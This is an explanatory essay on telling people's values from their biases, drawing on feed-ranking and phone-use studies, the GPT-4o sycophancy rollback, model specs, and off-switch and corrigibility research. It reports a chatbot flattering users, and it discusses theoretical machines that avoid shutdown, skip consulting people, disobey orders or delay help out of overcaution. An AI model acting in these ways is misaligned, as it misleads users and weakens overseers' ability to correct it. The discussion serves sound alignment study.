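A social media feed resembles the cafeteria display, since its order affects what people choose. The program that sets the order estimates what each user wants, mostly from what that user has done before. Chatbots learn partly from which answers people approve of. Huge numbers of people use both, so their failures show which misreadings of behaviour happen outside the laboratory.

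### Feeds that rank by engagement

In April 2023, Twitter's ranking program predicted whether a user would engage with each tweet in any of ten ways, such as replying, retweeting or staying on it for at least two minutes. Ranking tweets by these predictions amounts to assuming that people engage with what they want to see. The assumption has some basis, since someone who reads every post about gardening and skips every post about golf probably prefers gardening.

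In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) checked the model by asking users. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter regularly. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the program would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one. The chronological feed is a useful baseline because it already reflects each person's deliberate choice of whom to follow.

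| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| Users want to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Users want to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author (all tweets) | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author (political tweets) | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |

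Across all tweets, the program did slightly better than chronological order. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked feed would be rated higher than a random one from the chronological feed about 52% of the time. For political tweets the figure would be about 45%, so users would have preferred the chronological feed's selection. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

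A man might reply to every provocation from a politician he detests, then tell researchers that he doesn't want to see such tweets. His replies may be lapses and his survey answer an expression of his values, or he may enjoy the fight and be embarrassed to admit it. Twitter's program in effect treated his replies as evidence of what he wanted. Milli and colleagues give more weight to the survey, because people reflect more when answering a question than when scrolling. Favouring the more reflective response is also a normative assumption, though many people would accept it.

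The researchers also simulated a feed built from the survey answers. They scored each tweet 1 for "Yes", 0 for "Indifferent" and −1 for "No", and kept each user's ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. This feed contained less anger and partisanship than the ranked one. But almost all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets that came from the user's opponents or attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the ranked feed.

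People who had time to think still wanted to read attacks on the other side. Milli and colleagues discuss a theory that such material attracts people because of a bias that ranking programs exploit, but their own results suggest that the attraction is at least partly a deliberate preference. A designer who treated it as a bias would have to overrule what users say as well as what they do, and informed people could easily disagree about whether that was help or censorship.

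Designers can partly avoid this problem by changing how a feed breaks ties. A user gives many tweets the same score, and the simulated feed broke these ties at random. When Milli and colleagues broke them in favour of tweets without hostility towards opponents, the feed contained much less hostility and did not become more one-sided. The change never replaced a tweet with one the user had rated lower, so nobody had to decide whether a taste for hostility is a value or a bias. This works only for ties, and the designer still has to choose when a user prefers the hostile tweet.

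The study is limited by its small pool of tweets. The simulated feed had only about twenty per person to rank, roughly half of them picked for engagement, so it may have had few civil tweets from opponents to offer. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The baseline itself reflects the ranking program's influence, because people tend to follow accounts that the program has already shown them.

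### The share of use that people regret

To correct a feed for temptation, designers would need to know how much of people's use goes against their own wishes. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated this through an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. They studied the use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting on their phones.

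A randomly chosen group of participants could set daily time limits in an app that recorded their phone use. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and people usually couldn't override a limit after reaching it. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits tight enough to constrain their use and kept using them into the final weeks. The group's phone use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

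The economists also offered some participants, again chosen at random, $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after they stopped and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, apparently because use increases the desire for later use.

From these two findings, Allcott and colleagues estimate in their model that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of what participants were using at the start. They say that people have a self-control problem if they use more today than they would have chosen for themselves in advance. They assume that the time limits removed such problems completely, which makes the direct effect 22 minutes a day. Habit accounts for the rest, because using more on one day makes people want to use more the next.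 If the limits removed only part of the problem, the true figure would be higher. Brookings' *Digital addiction*, a 2026 policy brief by the same economists, still puts the share at about one-third.

Besides the phone records, the calculation needs an assumption that the choice a person makes in advance reflects what they value and the choice they make in the moment is a mistake. Someone who took the choice in the moment as the value instead would say that a timer took away 22 minutes people wanted to spend, and would put the share of mistaken use at zero. This is the same disagreement as in the example of the impatient saver, but about an evening on Instagram instead of $100.

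Allcott and colleagues have good reasons for their interpretation. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. Those with limits reported that their screen time was closer to their ideal, they lost less sleep to their phones, and they put off less work. The benefits were larger for people who had said beforehand that they wanted to cut down. These results make it hard to maintain that none of the use was a mistake.

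The evidence for the full 48 minutes is weaker. Because changes took effect the next day, participants made nearly all their decisions about limits in advance and had almost no say while using their phones. Participants who earned the payments reported better concentration, but the economists found no statistically significant change in their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The participants had also volunteered through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys walked people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal. The model assumes that habits fade at a steady rate, though most of the alternative assumptions the economists tried gave a larger effect.

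Even a perfect average would not determine what a feed should do for a particular person. Participants started at about two and a half hours of use a day, and an engagement record counts all of that time as evidence of what the person wants. About a fifth of the people who could set limits never set one that constrained them. They may have been content with their use or the least able to control it, and the record looks much the same in either case.

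### A chatbot that learned to flatter

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a chatbot that flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by having the model write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

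In an invented example, a woman who has just quarrelled with her manager asks whether to resign tonight. One answer advises her to sleep on it, and the other praises her courage. The cautious answer is worth 3 to her and the flattering one 1, but the flattery also gives her pleasure, which adds 3 to her rating. She therefore rates the answers 3 and 4. A system that treats her ratings as measures of what the answers are worth to her will score the flattering answer 1 higher, when it is worth 2 less. More ratings with the same bias will increase the system's confidence without correcting the error.

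Now suppose that training combines a main signal, which correctly favours the cautious answer by 2, with user feedback that favours the flattering one by 1. If feedback has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the cautious answer leads by

2(1 − w) − w = 2 − 3w

It leads by 0.8 when w is 0.4, by 0.5 when w is 0.5 and by 0.2 when w is 0.6, but trails by 0.1 when w is 0.7. Several small changes that each look harmless can therefore reverse the result together.

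OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But this user trial relied on the same human model as the new training signal, namely that people approve of what serves them. If approval was misleading in training, it would also be misleading in the trial, so agreement between the two was poor evidence that either was right. Some expert testers thought the chatbot's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reaction.

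The company later called this the wrong decision and said "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". Armstrong and Mindermann would agree that the interpretation has to come from somewhere other than the feedback.

Optimists can fairly cite the episode as evidence for their view. The ambiguity passed the action test, and it could have harmed someone who resigned on impulse, but common knowledge was enough to resolve it without a theory of human error. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The programmer Simon Willison noted on 30 April that the chatbot's personality had become "a big story" and mentioned hearing from several journalists (Willison (2025), *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). By then OpenAI had rewritten the chatbot's standing instructions and restored the earlier version.

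No degenerate reading played any part. The training relied on the ordinary assumption that people like good answers, which is correct most of the time. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The other side of the dispute expects this kind of failure, where a sensible assumption fails in particular places while the usual measurements show no problem.

The public noticed the flattery because it was so crude. A chatbot that slanted its advice only slightly towards what each person hoped to hear might get equally good ratings and never be reported. The known failures are therefore biased towards the obvious ones, and their quick repair is weak evidence about how many others remain. For instance, Cheung and colleagues measured a preference for inaction in chatbots, which is much harder to spot in a single conversation than crude flattery.

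Agreeable behaviour isn't always a mistake. For example, a woman whose father has just died might ask whether she should have visited him more often. She may want comfort more than an accurate answer, and her friends could disagree about which would be better for her. Removing the extra reward for thumbs-up ratings stops the worst flattery, but it doesn't settle how much comfort a good answer should contain.

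### Mistaken inference and commercial motives

Companies also have reasons to give people things they don't want. We can distinguish this problem from a failure to infer users' values by asking whether a company would treat users better if it knew their values perfectly. If it would carry on as before, the problem is its motives.

A feed that earns money from advertising would probably mistake some of its users' weaknesses for values and knowingly exploit others. Milli and colleagues note that platforms seldom observe what users say they want, because few people fill in surveys or press a button to reject a recommendation. Platforms have much more data on engagement. A company could ask users more often what they want, but it also earns money from the time they regret spending, and perfect knowledge of their weaknesses would help it capture more of that time. Some of the harm from feeds would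 therefore remain even if the problem of separating values from biases were completely solved, so not all of that harm is evidence for the theorem's importance.

The GPT-4o episode looks more like mistaken inference, because OpenAI withdrew a version that users had rated well. A company interested only in approval would have had less reason to do that. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the account of what went wrong is OpenAI's own and the bad publicity gave it a commercial reason to act.

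In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the thinking behind its rules, OpenAI commits to optimising answers for the benefit of users, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Even a company that keeps this promise in good faith needs to know which time is beneficial. Allcott and colleagues could answer that question only by deciding that choices made in advance count for more.

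### Normative assumptions written in words

Developers now state many such decisions in plain language and train their models to follow them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a major revision on 29 October 2026. The revised Model Spec starts from faithfulness to human intent and treats a person's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what they value. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should still try to understand what people want instead of following their words to the letter.

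In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns against two opposite errors. The first is to build a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", as GPT-4o did. The second is to build one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and puts its own judgement in place of the person's. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might later regret. The model may mention what the sender has overlooked and help them to reflect, but even if it expects them to change their mind later, it must not act as though they already had.

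The assistant warns the sender of the email and then does as they ask, so it doesn't have to determine whether the anger is a value or a bias. A similar rule lets an adult refuse a blood transfusion. Likewise, if the smoker who has never tried to quit asks for cigarettes, the assistant may mention the risk and then buy them.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, takes a somewhat different approach. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the character and values that Anthropic wants its models to have. They mostly prefer good judgement to strict rules because rules don't cover every situation, although they accept that judgement is less predictable and harder to check. They also define helping partly by what the user would endorse on reflection, for example when someone comes to rely on Claude. The table compares the key phrases from the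 two documents.

| Document | Wording | What it settles | What it leaves to judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model Spec | Against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" | A good rating doesn't prove that an answer was good | How much a rating should count |
| Model Spec | Against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" | The model may warn, but the user decides | When to warn, and what to mention first |
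| Constitution | Help is not "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" | Neither literal obedience nor approval is enough | Which of a person's interests are the "deep" ones |
| Constitution | Users are "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them" | A strong presumption against overruling them | What to do when their judgements conflict |

The reflective endorsement test works well for the woman who wants to resign tonight, since most people can guess what she would think a week later. It is less helpful for the impatient saver, since people disagree about whether reflection would make her more patient. The Allais experiments also suggest that the test has limits, because careful argument left the participants about as divided as before.

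Instructions avoid this difficulty, but a capable assistant makes many choices that nobody has instructed it about. Suppose the man who watches television out of habit asks an assistant to plan his week and doesn't mention his evenings. The assistant has to plan them using only his past behaviour and whatever he has said about himself. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revised Spec includes new guidance on how past conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people prefer. OpenAI explicitly says the model should not conclude that a user wants a slanted answer merely because it thinks the user would like to hear one. The man's evenings are a harder case, because watching television seven nights out of ten is real evidence about him, but it could reflect a preference or only a habit.

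Mowshowitz likes much of the revision, but his main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An angry email is an easy example in this sense, because few people would either defend sending it without a second thought or want software to block it.

Outsiders can read written assumptions and object to them, which is a clear advantage over the assumption inside an engagement feed. OpenAI has asked people where they disagree with the balance in the new Spec, and users and developers can change most of the defaults. But writing an assumption down doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI had discouraged sycophancy in writing before GPT-4o became sycophantic, and Constantin reports that OpenAI has admitted that current models "do not yet fully reflect" the revised Spec.

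Checking whether a model complies with the Spec again requires human judgement. For an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade answers against written criteria. To test the criteria, people labelled sample answers as compliant or not, and researchers compared these labels with the grader's verdicts. Where the two differed, the researchers reviewed the case by hand to decide whether the criteria, the grader or the human label was wrong. This procedure should work well where people agree on what a good answer is, but in contested cases the verdict may depend on who does the labelling.

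A person's own instructions can also conflict, as the saver's would on day 30. A user might ask an assistant on Monday to block Instagram after half an hour each evening and to ignore any later plea to lift the block. On Tuesday night, after 30 minutes, she asks for it back. If the assistant warns her and then obeys, it respects her current decision, but the block becomes a flexible limit like those phones already had when Allcott and colleagues ran their experiment. They built their own app because they wanted limits that people couldn't immediately override. If the assistant refuses, it follows Monday's instruction and overrules Tuesday's. The principle that instructions are the clearest signal of what she values supports both requests.

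## Whether more capable systems make the remaining ambiguity costlier

An assistant that follows the wrong day's instruction about Instagram wastes an evening of its user's time. The people most worried about the ambiguity have in mind systems that would run companies or design cities on people's behalf, and do it better than people can. Nobody has built such a system yet, so the evidence consists of arguments, theorems about very simple games and a few simulations. These can show how a loss might happen but not how likely it is.

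Greater capability could make the ambiguity between values and biases less harmful or more harmful. A more capable system will have more information about people, so it should resolve more of the ambiguity that information can resolve. But people will also trust it with larger decisions, and its plans will differ more from what they would have done themselves.

### Which behaviour to discard

Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and the person's complete policy. He thinks even this version "remains wide open".

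A system that only has to match an expert doesn't need to separate the expert's values from their biases. It can predict what the expert would do and do the same, and better predictions make it a better copy. But a perfect copy repeats all the expert's mistakes. To do better than the expert, the system has to discard some of the expert's behaviour and keep the rest, and it can't use predictive accuracy to decide which part to discard. Christiano therefore regards the model of the expert's errors as "the main affair".

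He thinks a simple error model is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. A woman might drive to work every day although she could take the train. A self-driving car only needs the location of her office, and everyone agrees that hitting the kerb is a mistake. A system that designs her city needs to determine whether she drives because she likes it or out of habit, since liking it would favour roads and habit would favour railways. Whatever it builds will also influence how her children prefer to travel.

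In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano distinguishes two aims for a system that learns what its user wants. A narrow system learns the user's immediate subgoals, such as scheduling an appointment. An ambitious one learns the user's very long-term preferences, well enough to keep acting on them if the user died tomorrow. Even a very capable system hardly needs a theory of human error if its task is narrow, such as proving a stated theorem. How much harm the ambiguity does depends on what people delegate, and capability matters mainly because people delegate more to capable systems.

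Delegating more to a system also puts it in unfamiliar situations, where its past behaviour is a weaker guide. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Observers know how well each works in ordinary patients, but the AI then meets patients whose blood pressure is controlled by another drug. Two models of what the AI believes fit all the earlier data equally well. Under one, it expects the first treatment to succeed in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%. Under the other, it expects 80% and 40%, so the observers can't tell which treatment it will choose.

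This ambiguity concerns an AI's beliefs, not a person's values, so it only illustrates the problem. Bellot and colleagues also show that past behaviour can sometimes rule out certain choices in a new situation, and does so more easily when the new conditions were already common in the past. By analogy, we expect a shopping assistant to have plenty of relevant evidence about its user, and a system that redesigns her city to have much less.

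### One decision in a hundred

Suppose two readings of a person imply the same action in 99 of 100 decisions. The assistant has a one-in-two chance of following the wrong reading, in which case it loses everything at stake in the remaining decision. Each of the other 99 decisions has a stake of 1.

| The disputed decision | Total at stake | Expected loss | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
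| Has an average stake of 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Has a stake of 1,000 | 1,099 | 500 | 45% |
| Falls at random among 99 stakes of 1 and one of 1,000 | 1,099 | 5.5 | 0.5% |

In every row, the readings disagree about exactly one decision, so a test that counted decisions would show 99% agreement. Yet the expected loss in the second row is a thousand times the loss in the first. The last row has the same stakes as the second, but ambiguity is no more likely to fall on the large decision than on any other, and the expected loss drops back to half a per cent of the total.

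In general, let q be the chance of following the wrong reading and n the number of decisions. Let a be 1 where the readings disagree and 0 where they agree, and let s be the stake. Then

expected loss = q × n × [mean(a) × mean(s) + Cov(a, s)]

The covariance, Cov(a, s), measures how much ambiguity and high stakes occur together. It is zero in the first row and about 9.9 in the second, where it accounts for nearly all the loss. Adding ten disputed decisions with a stake of 1 to the second row would raise the expected loss from 500 to 505. A developer could then settle those ten of the eleven disputes and remove only about 1% of the loss.

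No study has measured this covariance for real decisions. It may be positive for very capable systems, because the largest decisions tend to be rare and unfamiliar. A person may buy coffee thousands of times but choose a pension only once or twice. However, people take more care over large decisions. The calculation also assumes that the assistant picks a reading and acts on it, but a well-designed system might consult the person before making a large decision.

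### A machine that defers

Russell wants machines that never assume they fully know what people want. He explained on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that such a machine has a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off, because it might be about to do something they would dislike.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a small game, with Russell as a co-author. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person approve or stop it. The action is worth U to her, which the robot doesn't know, and switching off is worth 0. If π(U) is the probability that she approves an action worth U, the robot's incentive to propose and wait is

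Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

If she approves exactly the actions that are good for her, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for her.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant considering whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees 60% of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

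This works because Alice's answer reflects her values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who make mistakes, but they assume noisy rationality, on which people mostly err in "unimportant" situations. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π′(U) is the rate at which her approval rises with the value of the action, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting pays if the robot is very uncertain and her approval follows value closely. It never pays if her approval tends to fall as the value rises. It would also be irresponsible, they point out, for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler travelling alone.

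Contested cases fit these assumptions badly. Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer only if the person's answer would help to distinguish the possibilities. Suppose the impatient saver's assistant assigns equal probability to her impatience being a mistake or a value, and is choosing whether to wait for the $110. Waiting gains her $10 if her impatience is a mistake and costs her the equivalent of $6.50 if it is a value, an average gain of $1.75. If the assistant asks, she will say no in either case, because both explanations predict the same behaviour, and the gain will be zero. An assistant that maximises her expected reward will therefore wait without asking, despite its uncertainty about her.

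Neth shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can be enough. Suppose Rob thinks that another hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking is now worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 when ε exceeds about 1.2%. Alice might mislead Rob because he mishears her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself about what she wants.

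The threshold is so low because Rob is already 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel. In Russell's original example, where Rob is only 60% sure, the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε, and Alice could mislead Rob almost 31% of the time before asking stopped being worthwhile. So the more confident a machine is, the fewer misleading answers it takes to make deferring not worthwhile, and a machine that has learned a lot about people will often be confident.

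Neth accepts that Rob is right not to ask when the answer is unlikely to help, provided Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But deference was meant to protect people from machines whose designers had got something wrong, and here that protection depends on the designers having got the initial beliefs right. Neth borrows a higher-stakes example from Russell, in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough that people would accept this, it may go ahead without asking. Such cases might be rare, but Neth argues that one irreversible mistake could be catastrophic, and that people mislead others about their preferences too often for anyone to assume the risk is tiny.

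### When the machine's model of the person is wrong

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that takes orders from a person who sometimes gives bad ones. A robot with a correct model of her does better by working out her values and acting on them than by always obeying. It can do better only by disobeying some of her orders.

The researchers then gave simulated robots faulty models. A robot whose model left out some features the person cared about obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. The city system would be like the first robot if its designers forgot that people care about quiet streets. It would treat objections to a noisy road as errors, because its model would include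 no reason for them.

Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot obey its first ten orders and check whether its own model would have led it to do the same. If not, it should keep obeying. In their simulations, this test helped robots whose models were missing features without holding back the others. They conclude that designers should for now err on the side of obedience. But their simulated people erred at random, so the results don't show how well the test would detect a systematic bias.

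*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that would pass a test of this kind and still do harm. The robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. It watches the person choose the good one every time, counts each choice as a correct prediction, and then performs the bad one.

Carey's main example is a choice between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's values. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, in which case the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. This robot is uncertain about the person's values, as Russell recommends, but every possibility it considers favours the risky action, so an order to stop doesn't change its choice. The disaster happens 5% of the time, for an expected loss of 2.5, which is more than the person could ever gain from the robot.

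A sign error is plausible, since the language model that judged bias for Horter and colleagues made the same kind of error. Carey proposes a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately. In the example, a robot that has to obey this module brings the person an average gain of 0.9. A faulty robot might still find a way to avoid situations in which the module works.

Deference can weaken even without errors. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a machine with information a person lacks will sometimes avoid shutdown, even if she is perfectly rational and the machine is trying to help her. It may predict that she would stop a good plan only because she is missing some fact. Avoiding shutdown is then good for her if its model of her is right. The more information a system has that people lack, the more often this situation will arise, and the harder it will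 be for them to tell whether the system is right.

### Following instructions and asking

A developer can require a system to ask and then obey, as the written rules for current chatbots largely do. The saver's assistant would then take the $100 because she told it to, whether or not it expected any benefit from asking. This is an advantage over deference that depends on such a calculation.

But people's instructions and answers also need interpretation. Russell calls requests "just another kind of behavior". If someone at a petrol station in the desert asks for coffee and the station has none, a sensible robot offers tea rather than setting off for the nearest town, 250 miles away.

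Answers can also be wrong. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) includes a simple model of a robot that can ask a person to confirm a command several times. As her error rate rises, the robot asks more often up to a point, then less, because she increasingly fails to confirm correct commands. If she gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, she confirms a correct command all three times it asks in about 86% of cases. At an error rate of 30%, this falls to 34%.

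Repeated questions can filter out random slips, but not a stable bias, which the saver's impatience may be.

A system that learns from people's answers may also influence them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, on which Armstrong worked, warns that a system could exploit people's biases, even by accident, while learning what they want. It describes how to prevent this by making the learning process "uninfluenceable", so that what the system learns depends only on its environment and not on its own actions. This would stop the system from steering people towards answers that are easy to satisfy, but it wouldn't show whether an answer the system hadn't influenced expressed a value or a bias.

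Christiano gives a stronger reply in defence of asking in another essay on Arbital, where he points out that people have preferences about how a robot behaves towards them as well as about results. If we asked someone whether a robot should avoid them so that they couldn't correct it, they would say no. A robot could learn this in the same way as it learns anything else, and that preference would then work like a robust instruction. Hardly anyone would call the wish to stay in control of a robot a bias, so a system can learn it without settling the cases where people disagree about what is a bias. The system still needs another rule for choices that nobody thinks to correct, or that people notice too late.

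### Norms for a role

All these approaches assume that the person has a set of preferences for the machine to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function someone has is different from being unsure whether they have one. The cafeteria customer who wants whatever comes first may not have one, in which case a machine couldn't discover it by asking him more questions about cake and fruit.

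Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose aligning a general assistant with the standards of a good assistant instead of a learned reward function. They accept that a learned reward function can work for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how they want to trade quality against cost. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants. When two options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice instead of pretending to know which is better.

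Human professionals already work like this. A financial adviser can tell the saver that waiting a day would get her $10 more, and then do as she decides. The adviser doesn't need a theory of her impatience. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that chatbot training partly follows the same approach, because the people who compare answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would want it themselves.

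Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to choose the norms collectively. Rather than simply adding up everyone's preferences, they would look for standards that the affected people could agree on, perhaps giving extra weight to those whom a mistake would hurt most. Informed people who disagree about whether smoking is a mistake may still agree on how an assistant should treat smokers, just as many doctors and patients who disagree about refusing blood transfusions agree on how to treat someone who refuses one.

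Some of the proposed norms again raise the problem of separating values from biases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, and that an assistant should let those values change only in acceptable ways. To apply the first norm to a smoker who asks for cigarettes, an assistant must know whether the request conflicts with his values. To apply the second, it must distinguish acceptable from unacceptable change, and they admit that it isn't obvious how.

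Even so, people can object to a public norm, as they can to developers' written rules. Some suitable norms already exist for large decisions. A city planner has to publish plans, hear objections and get approval from elected officials, whatever the planner believes about why people drive. An AI planning system could follow the same procedure, though residents and officials might find its plans much harder to understand than a human planner's.

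### Acting only where the readings agree

A system could also limit itself to actions that are acceptable under every interpretation of people's values that ordinary assumptions allow. If it's unclear whether people drive because they like it or out of habit, the system might paint a temporary bus lane before anyone demolishes a road. People who like driving lose little, people who drive out of habit can try the bus, and the city can remove the paint.

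A reader of Christiano's essay suggested a similar rule of protecting people's agency when their preferences are unclear, even though this predictably satisfies some preferences less well. *A Fair Objective* develops a version of this idea, in which a robot tries to preserve people's power to reach their goals, whatever these are. The robot avoids overwhelming people with options and makes binding commitments about its own behaviour so that they can plan around it.

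But the robot still relies on a model of human error. In these examples, people either are noisily rational or err at a fixed rate. Agency can also be ambiguous. Buying cigarettes for the smoker preserves his power to smoke but may weaken his power to quit, and refusing does the opposite.

The rule also depends on which readings the designers leave open. If they exclude too many, the system will be confident without good reason. If they leave open the reading on which people want the opposite of what they choose, hardly any action will be acceptable under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in their game. A robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was easier to correct but produced less value. The loss was sharper when the robot had more actions to choose from, and a system that designs cities would have an enormous number.

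Neth points out that an agent that gives special weight to the worst outcome can have a reason to avoid free information, because the information might be misleading. A designer who made an agent cautious in this way could end up with one that preferred not to consult people.

Caution does the most harm through delay. A system that isn't sure whether people's reluctance to cause a death is a value or a bias might withhold the vaccine that kills half as many children as the disease while it looks for one safe enough to be acceptable either way. For every million children who go without the existing vaccine in the meantime, 500 more will die.
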